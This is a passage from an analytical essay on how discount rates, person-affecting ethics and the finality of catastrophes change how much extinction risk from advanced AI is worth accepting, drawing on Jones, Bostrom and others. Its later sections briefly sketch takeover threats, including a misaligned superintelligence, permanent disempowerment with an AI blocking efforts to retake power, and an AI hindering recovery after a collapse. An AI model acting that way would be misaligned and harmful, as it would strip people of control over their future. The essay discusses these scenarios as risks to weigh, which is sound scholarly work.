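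The British government combines both reasons in a single rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets it at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years of a project. Pure time preference makes up 0.5 percentage points and catastrophic risk 1 point. The remaining 2 points reflect expected growth in incomes, because an extra pound is worth less to richer people. Jones's γ already accounts for that, so anyone who put the full 3.5% into his model would count it twice. Without those 2 points, the rate is 1.5%, the rate British officials use for health.

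Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, point out that the discount rate's allowance for catastrophic risk combines extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. They also recommend lowering the rate by half a percentage point to allow for rare disasters that people survive, since benefits are worth more to people who have become poorer. The risk of extinction raises the rate because extinction would leave nobody to benefit.

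There is little agreement on the right numbers. Freeman and Groom would keep pure time preference at 0.5%, but acknowledge that good estimates are scarce and that it is zero under some ethical approaches. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted their own future at an average of 33% a year, while economy-wide models typically use about 5%. For extinction alone, the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed 0.1% a year, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

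The distinction matters for AI because a new system could change how long people live or how likely humanity is to survive, which would change the part of the discount rate that reflects the risk of death or extinction, but not pure time preference.

### Early gains and late gains

Suppose life without AI has the same value every year for ever, and launching a system carries an immediate risk of extinction. An "early" system would double the value of each of the next 50 years only. A "late" system would instead double the value of every year after those 50.

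Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% raises the break-even risk from 28% to 48% for the early system and lowers it from 38% to 8% for the late one. The higher rate therefore makes the planner more willing to gamble on the early system and much less willing to gamble on the late one, even though extinction destroys the same future in both cases.

### Why patience rules out gambling for wealth

In Jones's model, wealth is an early gain. If AI makes consumption infinite at once but does not change mortality, the highest acceptable risk is

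1 / (1 + (γ − 1)*v*) × *r* / (*r* + (γ − 1)*g*₀).

Here *v* is the value of a year of life today, *g*₀ is the ordinary growth rate and *r* is the effective discount rate, which equals pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate. With γ = 2, *v* = 6 and *g*₀ = 2%, the formula becomes (1/7) × *r* / (*r* + 2%).

The 1/7 comes from the upper limit on utility, and the other factor comes from ordinary growth, which would halve the gap to that limit about every 35 years even without AI. Infinite wealth would only bring forward gains that people would eventually have had, whereas extinction is permanent. A patient planner gives much weight to distant centuries, when people would be almost equally well off with or without AI if they were still alive.

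Without discounting, the whole gain from infinite wealth is worth only about seven years of life at the highest possible utility. That would justify a risk of about 0.7% if humanity could otherwise expect to last 1,000 years, and almost none if it could expect to last a million.

| Effective discount rate without AI | Risk accepted for infinite wealth | Risk accepted for infinite wealth and half the mortality |
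|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 2% | 7% | 30% |
| 1% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.55% | 3% | 91% |

The rows for 2% and 0.55% are Jones's, and the others follow from his formulas. The risk worth taking for wealth alone falls towards zero as the discount rate does. In the last column, where AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, a lower discount rate makes the planner willing to accept far more risk.

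### Why longer lives reverse the result

Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate by half a percentage point, which makes only a modest difference when the rate starts at 2%. But a rate that starts at 0.55% falls to 0.05%. A constant stream of utility is worth 182 years of that utility at 0.55% and 2,000 years at 0.05%, so the gain ratio *R* is about 11. If the rate without AI were 0.5%, the rate with AI would be zero. Welfare with AI would then be infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

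These very high figures depend on Jones's fixed birth rate, which makes the population permanently grow half a percentage point faster than it would without AI. After 1,000 years, it is about 150 times as large. If the population followed its original path instead, the planner would again accept 3%.

Patience also makes a purely self-interested person willing to accept more risk for a longer life. If their yearly risk of death fell from 1% to 0.5%, their life expectancy would double. In exchange, they would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death with no pure time preference, and up to 12.5% with a pure time preference of 3% a year. So the reversal does not require extra people, but a cutoff above 50% does, unless AI extends life by more than Jones assumes.

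### When to launch

Bostrom finds that discounting can also make the best launch date earlier or later. He counts only people alive today and treats their risk of death separately, so his discount rate reflects only pure time preference. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe each year, but some people die during the wait. The table shows how long to wait if an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk and that risk falls by a tenth each year.

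| Pure time preference | Wait if life after launch is longer but no better | Wait if each year is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

(The 9.2 years follows from Bostrom's formula, and the other figures are his.)

When the only benefit of launching is longer life, most of the extra years are centuries away. Discounting makes them worth much less, but barely reduces the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy. Discounting therefore favours a longer wait for safety research. If life also becomes twice as good straight after launch, each year of delay is a year without that improvement, and an impatient person wants to launch sooner.

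Bostrom's formula gives an exact condition for the change of direction. Let *k* be how many times better a year of life is after launch, *s* the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the death rates before and after launch. Where some waiting is worthwhile, discounting brings the launch forward if

(*k* − 1) × *s* > *m*₀ − *m*₁.

With his death rates, the right-hand side is about 2.4% a year. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, life after launch has to be only 23% better for discounting to hasten the launch. If research cuts it by 1% a year, life has to be about 3.4 times as good. This explains an apparent exception in Bostrom's results. Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 22 years to 31 when the starting risk is 80%, research cuts it by 1% a year and life is twice as good after launch.

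These results assume a constant discount rate, but people often discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain this hesitation. A government with similar preferences could set a launch date and postpone it each time it arrived. Its policy would look cautious even if it had decided years earlier that the risk was worth taking.

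### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* assumes no pure time preference, so people discount the future only because of the risk of death or human extinction. Each year, people of every age face the same risk *m* of dying individually, and humanity faces a constant risk *M* of extinction. The paper also assumes that families are large enough not to die out by chance.

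A selfish individual therefore discounts at roughly *m* + *M*, while a family of constant size discounts only at *M*, because births replace the dead. In the long run, a planner who adds up everyone's utility also discounts at *M*. Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" view, which treats evolution as competition between genes. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth does not fully replace one death, and the discount rate falls between *M* and *m* + *M*.

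If *m* is 1% and *M* rises from 0.1% to 1%, the individual's discount rate rises from 1.1% to 2%, and the family's from 0.1% to 1%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that recognising a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in anything whose benefits come later, including measures against extinction. They make an exception for measures that people believe will work, because that belief would bring the discount rate back down.

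Nobody in their model chooses how much to spend on prevention, so they argue for the paradox and its exception in words. The exception seems to cover a large part of the problem, because the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk. Simple arithmetic shows when the paradox holds. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant *M*, humanity can expect to survive for about 1/*M* years. The table shows how many expected years three kinds of prevention would add.

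| What prevention achieves | Gain if the yearly risk is 0.2% | Gain if the yearly risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a separate, one-off 1% risk | 5 years | 0.5 years |
| Halves the yearly risk for one year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Cuts the yearly risk to 0.1% for good | 500 years | 950 years |

The paradox holds in the top row, where saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another will probably destroy it soon. The middle row matches a result by the philosopher David Thorstad. According to a *Summary* of his work, halving a 20% risk is exactly as valuable in his simple model as halving a 2% risk. In the bottom row, the incentive to act is stronger when the danger is greater.

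A one-off risk from launching AI belongs in the top row if AI would leave other dangers unchanged. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes to Jones's rate of 0.55% would raise the risk his planner accepts for infinite wealth from 3% to 6%. So a planner who is more pessimistic about nuclear war and pandemics should accept a higher risk from AI, even if AI would do nothing to prevent either.

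### A time horizon in place of a discount rate

The least-ruin rule has no discount rate, but anyone who uses it has to choose a period over which to count the risk. Suppose that launching an AI system carries a one-off 10% risk of extinction but, if it goes well, ends a background risk of 0.2% a year. Holding back carries a total risk of about 4% over 20 years, so it is the least-ruin choice for that period. Launching becomes the least-ruin choice for periods longer than about 53 years, because the risk from holding back then exceeds 10%, reaching 18% over 100 years.

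Expected value gives a similar answer. If each year of life is equally good with or without AI, launching has the higher expected value only at discount rates below 1.8%. A constant stream of benefits discounted at 1.8% is worth about 56 years of those benefits, so this rate is roughly equivalent to a 56-year horizon. The table gives the equivalent discount rates for other horizons.

| Horizon | Highest one-off risk under least ruin | Equivalent discount rate | Highest one-off risk under expected value |
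|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 50 years | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 100 years | 18% | 1% | 17% |
| 1,000 years | 86% | 0.1% | 67% |

With no time limit, a constant background risk makes ruin certain for anyone who never launches. The least-ruin rule would then recommend launching even at a 99% risk of ruin, because a 1% chance of permanent safety is better than none. A patient planner in Jones's model reaches much the same conclusion when AI also halves mortality.

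A longer horizon can also count against launching. If AI removed a one-off 5% risk of nuclear war but added a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, launching would be the safer choice only over horizons shorter than about 51 years.

A time horizon is cruder than a discount rate. With a 50-year horizon, extinction next year counts the same as extinction in year 49, and extinction in year 51 does not count at all. A horizon is also easier to overlook. A government that promises to minimise the risk of catastrophe "this century" may not realise that its target gives no weight to catastrophes in the next.

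## Does it matter whether only existing people count?

A time horizon leaves out people who live after a certain date. On a person-affecting view, most people who would be born before that date don't count either, because someone who is never born has not lost anything. This matters for AI because success might greatly lengthen the lives of people who already exist, while failure might mean that nobody else is ever born.

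### Existing people or everyone

Thornley compares two donations in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. A donation to a malaria charity gives an existing person 70 more years of life. A donation to a charity that works to prevent nuclear war adds 700 years in expectation, but mostly for people who would live far in the future and may never exist. On an impersonal view, 700 good years are better than 70, but on a person-affecting view the 70 years can matter more.

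The usual case for person-affecting views starts from the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen explain why this tends to exclude the far future. Almost anything people do now affects who will be born later. If existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, today's choices cannot make those later people better off, which leaves only people who are alive now or will be very soon. Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. Some also think that creating a miserable life makes the world worse even though creating a happy one does not make it better, so for them the far future may matter a great deal.

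Suppose someone had offered the people of 1800 a drug that would either let them all live for centuries or kill them all, with even odds. On a strict person-affecting view, they would have had a strong reason to take it, and the 50% chance that nobody alive today would ever have existed would have been no reason to refuse. Critics think this shows the view is wrong. Its defenders reply that if the drug had killed everyone, there would have been nobody to miss out. Many people take a position in between, giving some weight to people who might exist and more to those who already do.

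Someone can also agree that future people matter but set the far future aside, perhaps because they discount later benefits or doubt that anyone can predict how today's choices will affect distant centuries. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes the idea that the threat of extinction puts AI in a different category from housing policy, medicine or war. People who reason this way may favour similar policies to someone with a person-affecting view, but they still count children born next year.

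### Whose ruin?

A rule about avoiding ruin must also specify whose ruin to avoid. *Ruin is forever (revisited)* (2018) quotes Taleb as writing, "I have a finite shelf life; humanity should have an infinite duration." For an individual, death is an absorbing state, and without new medicine it is nearly certain within a century. Humanity can outlast all its present members because births replace them. Taleb therefore wants rules that protect humanity, even if this leaves individuals worse off.

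The least-ruin rule gives very different advice when applied to each living person than when applied to humanity as a whole. Bostrom's averages are 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the yearly risk of death is constant in each case, a person's chance of surviving another century is 8% without superintelligence and 93% after a successful launch. Launching therefore reduces a typical person's risk of dying in the next century as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 91%. Over ten years, the limit is 22%. For humanity as a whole, the rule forbids launching at either level of risk unless holding back is more likely to end in extinction.

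### The go/no-go model

Bostrom uses expected years of life instead of a time horizon. In the simplest version of his model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. A successful launch would raise this to about 1,400 years if medicine could then hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year.

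If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The gain ratio *R* is 1,400 divided by 40, or 35, and the break-even risk is 1 − 1/35.

More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *k* be how many times better a year of life becomes. Launching then increases expected life, adjusted for quality, when

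*x* < 1 − *m*₁ / (*k* × *m*₀).

The table applies this formula to three life expectancies. The middle one is Gustafsson and Kosonen's estimate of how long people would live if ageing stopped and their death rate stayed at 0.13% a year, the rate for Americans aged 30.

| Years left after a successful launch | Break-even risk, same quality of life | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
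| 1,400 | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 770 | 95% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |

Halving the gain in lifespan barely changes the result. The break-even risk falls to a third only when the gain is much smaller, such as the 20 extra years in the bottom row.

The high figures depend on counting only people who already exist. An impersonal view adds up everyone's years, so longer lives add nothing to the total if births fall to match, as with Jones's planner. *R* is then 1, and no extra risk of extinction is worth taking for longevity alone.

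A near-term view, which counts everyone alive in the next 50 years and nobody later, falls between these extremes. About 62 million people die every year. If AI prevented all of those deaths and births continued as before, the population would be about 19% larger on average over the 50 years, so the break-even risk is 16%. The same medical breakthrough could therefore justify a risk of up to 97%, up to 16% or none, depending on whose years of life count.

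### What if the medicine fails, or comes anyway?

The model assumes that a successful launch brings the new medicine and that holding back does not. The break-even risk stays high even if the first assumption is weakened. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years of life and otherwise left them with 40, the break-even risk would still be 77%.

The second assumption matters more. If medicine had a 10% chance of producing the same long lives without superintelligence, in time for people alive today, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 87%. With a 50% chance, it would fall to 49%. If ordinary research were as likely as superintelligence to produce those long lives, taking the risk would bring no benefit.

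Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would be a reason to wait considerably longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, 50 years of safety research would carry a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting does today. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although it could change the answer more than most of the quantities he varies. Gustafsson and Kosonen also cite a warning that treatments may have to begin very early in life, so a discovery made soon could still come too late for today's adults. In that case, the row for 20 extra years may be more accurate than the row for 1,400.

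People may also value each extra year less the more years they have. Bostrom notes that few people would bet their life on a coin toss for a chance to double their remaining years. He represents this with the same family of formulas that Jones uses for wealth, but with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value length of life. A lifespan of *y* years is then worth *y* to the power of 0.74. A life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, so the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 93%. At a curvature of 0.35, the highest he tests, the break-even risk is 90%.

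With wealth, by contrast, changing γ from 1 to 2 reduced the acceptable risk from almost certain extinction to a few percent. The results differ because a curvature below 1 sets no upper limit on the value of a longer life. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems a higher risk than most people would take. Nobody has data on how people value their five-hundredth year. If 1,400 years were worth only twice as much as 40 years, the break-even risk would be 50%.

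### Wanting the world to go on

Most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to outlive them, and many want humanity to continue. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation replaces what people want with a measure of their well-being. He suggests that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a believable guess, but he cites no survey to support it.

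Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. That may be true of relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out grandchildren not yet born and any wish that there should be people in the year 2500. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss, argues that many people's own activities would lose value if no later generations were going to carry them on.

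One way to include these wishes is to suppose that a person values humanity's survival as much as some number of extra years of their own life. Adding that number to both sides of Bostrom's inequality gives the table below, which assumes that holding back carries no risk of extinction.

| Value placed on humanity's survival | Break-even risk if success means 1,400 years of life | Break-even risk if success means 60 years |
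|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 33% |
| 40 years of one's own life | 94% | 20% |
| 400 years | 76% | 4% |
| 4,000 years | 25% | 0.5% |

Someone in the second row would give up the rest of their life to save humanity, but no more than that. Even so, the prospect of living 1,400 years justifies almost as much risk as before. Concern for the future matters much more when the medical gain is modest. A person who would refuse a 1% risk must therefore care far more about humanity's survival than about their own, doubt that they would live 1,400 years, or place little value on living that long.

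Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom has replied to similar criticism online that the patient in his surgery analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform it. He also says that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible ethical position and it is worth knowing what each component implies. In the paper, he leaves the impersonal perspective for future work and says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

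Haggstrom thinks these qualifications let Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will take as advice. The qualifications are clear enough, and philosophers routinely explore views they do not fully hold. But the qualifications also mean that nobody can cite the 97% as a reason to launch without first defending the exclusion of future people.

### Killing most people so that a few live longer

Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his model could equally represent the expected share of the population that dies at launch. Critics have used this against him. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In a world of eight billion, the 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them, compared with 320 billion without a launch. The go/no-go calculation would count this as a slight improvement,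 but almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

The critics add that for anyone who gives even slight weight to the future, a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse than the certain deaths of all but 240 million people, because those survivors could rebuild. Even if the two were equally bad, as in Jones's model, people who would never accept the certain deaths would need a reason to accept the gamble.

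Bostrom replies that the model only identifies when launching raises life expectancy, and does not show that the risk is acceptable. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected results are the same. Some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and under the killing a few people gain centuries of life while everyone else dies. These distinctions are reasonable, but they weaken the original argument, because if it matters how deaths come about and how they are distributed, an increase in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

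### Who gains from speed and who from delay

The average of 40 remaining years covers people in very different situations. The table applies the go/no-go formula to people with 10, 40 and 70 years left, and also shows the chance that each would die during a ten-year wait. For simplicity, it still assumes a constant risk of death.

| Years left without AI | Break-even risk if success means 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years | Chance of dying during a ten-year wait |
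|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 67% | 63% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% | 22% |
| 70 | 95% | 22% | 13% |

If success means 1,400 years of life, old and young people have similar reasons to prefer launching now to never launching. They disagree mainly about timing, because a person with 70 years left will probably survive a ten-year wait for a safer launch and a person with ten years left probably won't. Bostrom concludes that old, sick, poor or miserable people should generally want an earlier launch than young, secure people. Poor people also have more reason to gamble in Jones's model. They have fewer years left on average, even though poorer countries have younger populations.

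Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a position philosophers call *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for speed, since the people who most need an early launch are generally also the worst off. His argument depends on ranking people by how they would fare if nothing changed. If priority goes instead to those whose lives turn out worst, the victims of a failed launch also have a strong claim. A ten-year-old killed by one, for example, would have lived far fewer years than almost any pensioner who died of old age while waiting.

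Bostrom considers several ways that lifespan could affect who counts as badly off. Giving priority to people with few years left favours speed. Giving priority to people who have had few years so far favours the young, and therefore delay, but he finds this priority implausible. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without treatment, and there is only one dose, the child does not seem to have the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

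The view that most favours waiting is what Bostrom calls the "full cup". On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before turning 70, and a successful launch would raise that to 39. The break-even risk is then only 5%, although it would be 53% if those years also became twice as good. A 75-year-old has little to gain or lose in length of life, so the interests of the young matter most.

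Bostrom rejects the full cup because old age today usually brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, all of which he expects AI to relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people over 80 value their lives, but weaker evidence that a healthy person of 300 would value another century as much as the first.

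Very long lives also make it harder to separate concern for existing people from concern for the far future. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that if a 30-year-old American has more than an 8% chance of benefiting from a treatment that stops ageing, most of that person's expected years of life lie more than a century away. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) considers digital copies of people's minds. If every copy of an existing person counted as that person, the number of people who count could grow indefinitely, and even a person-affecting view might give priority to the distant future.

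### What would selfish people pay for safety?

If success means 1,400 years of life, each percentage point of extinction risk lowers an existing person's life expectancy by 14 years, which gives that person a selfish reason to spend money on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will build advanced AI and concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on making it safer is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

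Jones again values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Over 10 to 20 years, this would justify spending 5–10% of income a year if it removed the whole risk. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

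In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which they either go extinct or live on. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*,

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk of extinction and *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. With an η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a *V* of 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

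In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

This figure is too high by the paper's own assumptions. Ten years of spending at 15.8% costs about 1.6 years of income. The paper values the rest of a person's life at that point at about 120 years of income, so removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about 0.4 years of income. The formula appears to count the fall in risk from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. Jones's simulations use the same formula. The best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them, but most would give zero if they included the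 full cost.

After the correction, spending is worthwhile on selfish grounds once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and the best amount is roughly 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 16% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates and Jones's assumptions about what money can achieve has reason to support heavy spending on safety, even if they give no weight to people who do not exist yet.

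At a 1% risk, whether any spending is justified can depend on whether future people count. Jones also tries a case with modest altruism, in which people care about one future generation as large as the present population. This raises his figure from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the full cost included, it raises the best amount from zero to about 5%.

Longer lives for existing people would have a similar effect. If success with AI tripled the value of the rest of a person's life, spending on safety would be worthwhile at any risk above about 0.8%, even for someone who cared only about themselves.

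## Is an AI catastrophe final, and does waiting avoid final outcomes?

Jones and Bostrom both model an AI catastrophe as the immediate death of everyone. Many of the disasters people fear from AI would be less final than that, and some would leave a world still worth living in. Waiting can also lead to irreversible outcomes. To compare waiting with going ahead fairly, we have to consider how final the bad outcomes of each would be.

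### From extinction to bounded disasters

An outcome is final if people can never escape it, regardless of how bad life is while it lasts. This includes small permanent losses but excludes a nuclear war followed by recovery, even though the war would be terrible.

Extinction is final by definition, but it is uncertain how often an AI disaster would cause it. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that everyone would die if someone deployed a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with people's). He suggests that the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be "plausibly as high as 100%". This holds only if the survivors also get the new medicine. On his figures, at least one person in 35 would have to survive and live another 1,400 years to match the 40 years that everyone has left now. If half of humanity survived with only their ordinary 40 years, certain misalignment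 would halve remaining life expectancy.

Under permanent disempowerment, people survive but AI systems hold the power. Gan makes irreversibility part of the definition of such a catastrophe. One reason to expect irreversibility is that an AI system in power could stop anyone from taking that power back. Human rulers have lost power by growing old, quarrelling with their allies or losing wars, and a system that can copy itself might at least avoid growing old. This is an argument by analogy, and there is no case to test it on.

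It is even less clear how bad disempowerment would be. In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI takes over the main decisions in both the good and the bad outcomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count an event as an existential catastrophe only if it causes extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A comfortable life under AI rule would not meet that definition, but it would count as a catastrophe in Gan's model.

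A collapse of civilisation might be reversible. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population eventually recovered. But recovering from an AI catastrophe could be harder, because the plague left tools, books and farmland intact, and an AI system still running after a collapse might try to prevent a recovery.

A catastrophe would lower humanity's chance of long-term survival even if recovery were complete, because people would have to live through the same dangers again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk of catastrophe may have been lower then, but people would face the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century a second time. One of their simulations starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the yearly risk rises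 to about 0.1% today. Over those 75 years, the risk adds up to about 4%. A collapse back to 1949, followed by recovery along the same path, would reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival from 65% to 62%.

A recoverable collapse is far less bad than extinction on an impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, the two can be almost equally bad, because most people alive today might die in the collapse and the rest might not live to see the recovery.

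Large but bounded disasters include mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy, and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production in many industries. These examples come from Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), an economic model of how fast to adopt a risky new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that such harms can be hard to undo. For instance, if schools come to depend on language models, it may be impossible to remove them even once it is clear that pupils are learning less. That harm would be irreversible, but it would not be ruin, because civilisation would carry on.

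### What recovery does to the break-even risk

Suppose holding back is riskless and leads to a future worth 1, and success with AI leads to one worth *R*. Let *v* be the average value of the future after a catastrophe, counting both the catastrophes people recover from and the ones they don't. The break-even risk is then

(*R* − 1) / (*R* − *v*).

If *R* is 1.5, the break-even risk is 33% when *v* is 0 and 50% when *v* is 0.5.

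| Gain ratio *R* | Catastrophe worth −1 | Worth 0 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5% | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

The value of the bad outcome matters most when the gain from AI is modest. The first column is for outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent oppression.

The least-ruin rule treats recovery differently because it counts only catastrophes from which people would not recover. If proceeding carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and people would recover in 60% of cases, the risk of ruin is 4%. A proposal that exceeded a 5% ceiling when every catastrophe counted as ruin would therefore fall below it.

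The possibility of recovery can lower the risk of ruin that an expected-value maximiser will accept. Suppose that *R* is 1.5, that people recover from half of all catastrophes, and that the recovered world is as good as if they had held back. The break-even risk of catastrophe rises from 33% to 50%, but only half of catastrophes now end in ruin, so the break-even risk of ruin falls from 33% to 25%. It falls because the recovered worlds still miss out on the gains from AI.

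Catastrophes that happen while people wait may also be recoverable, so counting every nuclear war as the end of civilisation makes the case for AI look stronger than it is. In an example where waiting carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, AI catastrophes are worth 0 and *R* is 1.5, the break-even risk is 47% if the catastrophes of waiting are also worth 0. The break-even risk falls to 40% if they are worth 0.5.

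### Final outcomes of waiting

Asteroids are a poor reason to hurry the development of advanced AI, although *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the alternative to making advanced AI go well is to wait for an asteroid. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the probability of natural hazards wiping out humanity is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. For human-made dangers, they use the Stern Review's assumption of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century.

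Background risk may not stay constant either. Bostrom expects it to rise as other powerful technologies develop. AI systems already in use can add to it too. Gan separates the hazard of operating existing models from the hazard of building more capable ones, and a pause in development removes only the second. Rejecting one technology can also increase the use of another. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the anti-nuclear movement, which increased coal use without campaigning for it, because demand for power kept growing.

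A temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom suggests one way this could happen even if everyone involved is consistent. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very ill, so it is in their own interest to wait a few decades for a safer launch. By then, other people of a similar age have replaced them, with the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it under a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

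Such a ban would be final for everyone who died before it ended, but not for humanity, because a later generation could repeal it. It also would not destroy everything of value. If *R* is 1.5, a permanent ban loses a third of what success would have brought. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar point about nuclear power, where regulation probably slowed American economic growth for 45 years without making those years catastrophic. Someone who believes that AI would let people live for 1,400 years would find this comparison less reassuring.

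Lasting authoritarian control would be a more serious outcome. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's "world in chains", in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. With no internal or external enemies, the regime might last as long as humanity does. Past dictatorships had foreign rivals and leaders who died, so the fall of so many is only weak evidence that this one would fall too.

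Bostrom warns that enforcing a worldwide ban on AI might lead to a regime of this kind. The risk depends partly on how long the ban lasts. At first, inspectors might only need to check that the largest data centres are idle. If chips and algorithms kept improving until dangerous models could run on home computers, governments would have to monitor far more people or let the ban fail. But proceeding with AI also risks authoritarian control, because advanced AI could make surveillance cheaper and help a small group seize power.

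### Which outcomes count as ruin?

Choosing to minimise "the risk of ruin from AI" nearly settles the decision in favour of waiting, because holding back almost always causes less AI-related ruin than proceeding, just as cancelling an operation always reduces the risk of dying in surgery. The least-ruin rule is biased towards waiting unless it also counts the ruin that waiting could bring.

Even if we count both sides, the advice can depend on what a person classes as ruin. The table uses made-up probabilities for one century and assumes that at most one of the outcomes happens. The last two columns show how the totals and the advice change as the list of outcomes classed as ruin grows from top to bottom.

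| Outcome added to the list | If we proceed | If we hold back | Total so far (proceed / hold back) | Least-ruin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0% | 3% / 0% | Hold back |
| Extinction from other causes | 1% | 5% | 4% / 5% | Proceed |
| Permanent disempowerment by AI | 4% | 0% | 8% / 5% | Hold back |
| Lasting authoritarian control | 1% | 2% | 9% / 7% | Hold back |
| A permanent ban on advanced AI | 0% | 5% | 9% / 12% | Proceed |

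The advice changes three times while the probabilities stay the same, because the least-ruin rule gives every outcome on the list equal weight, so a permanent ban counts as much as extinction. Someone who maximises expected value has the difficult task of deciding how bad each outcome is, but adding a mild one then makes only a small difference. A defender of the least-ruin rule could restrict the list to extinction. That is clear and principled, but it treats permanent enslavement as an ordinary harm.

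### Risk from time and risk from progress

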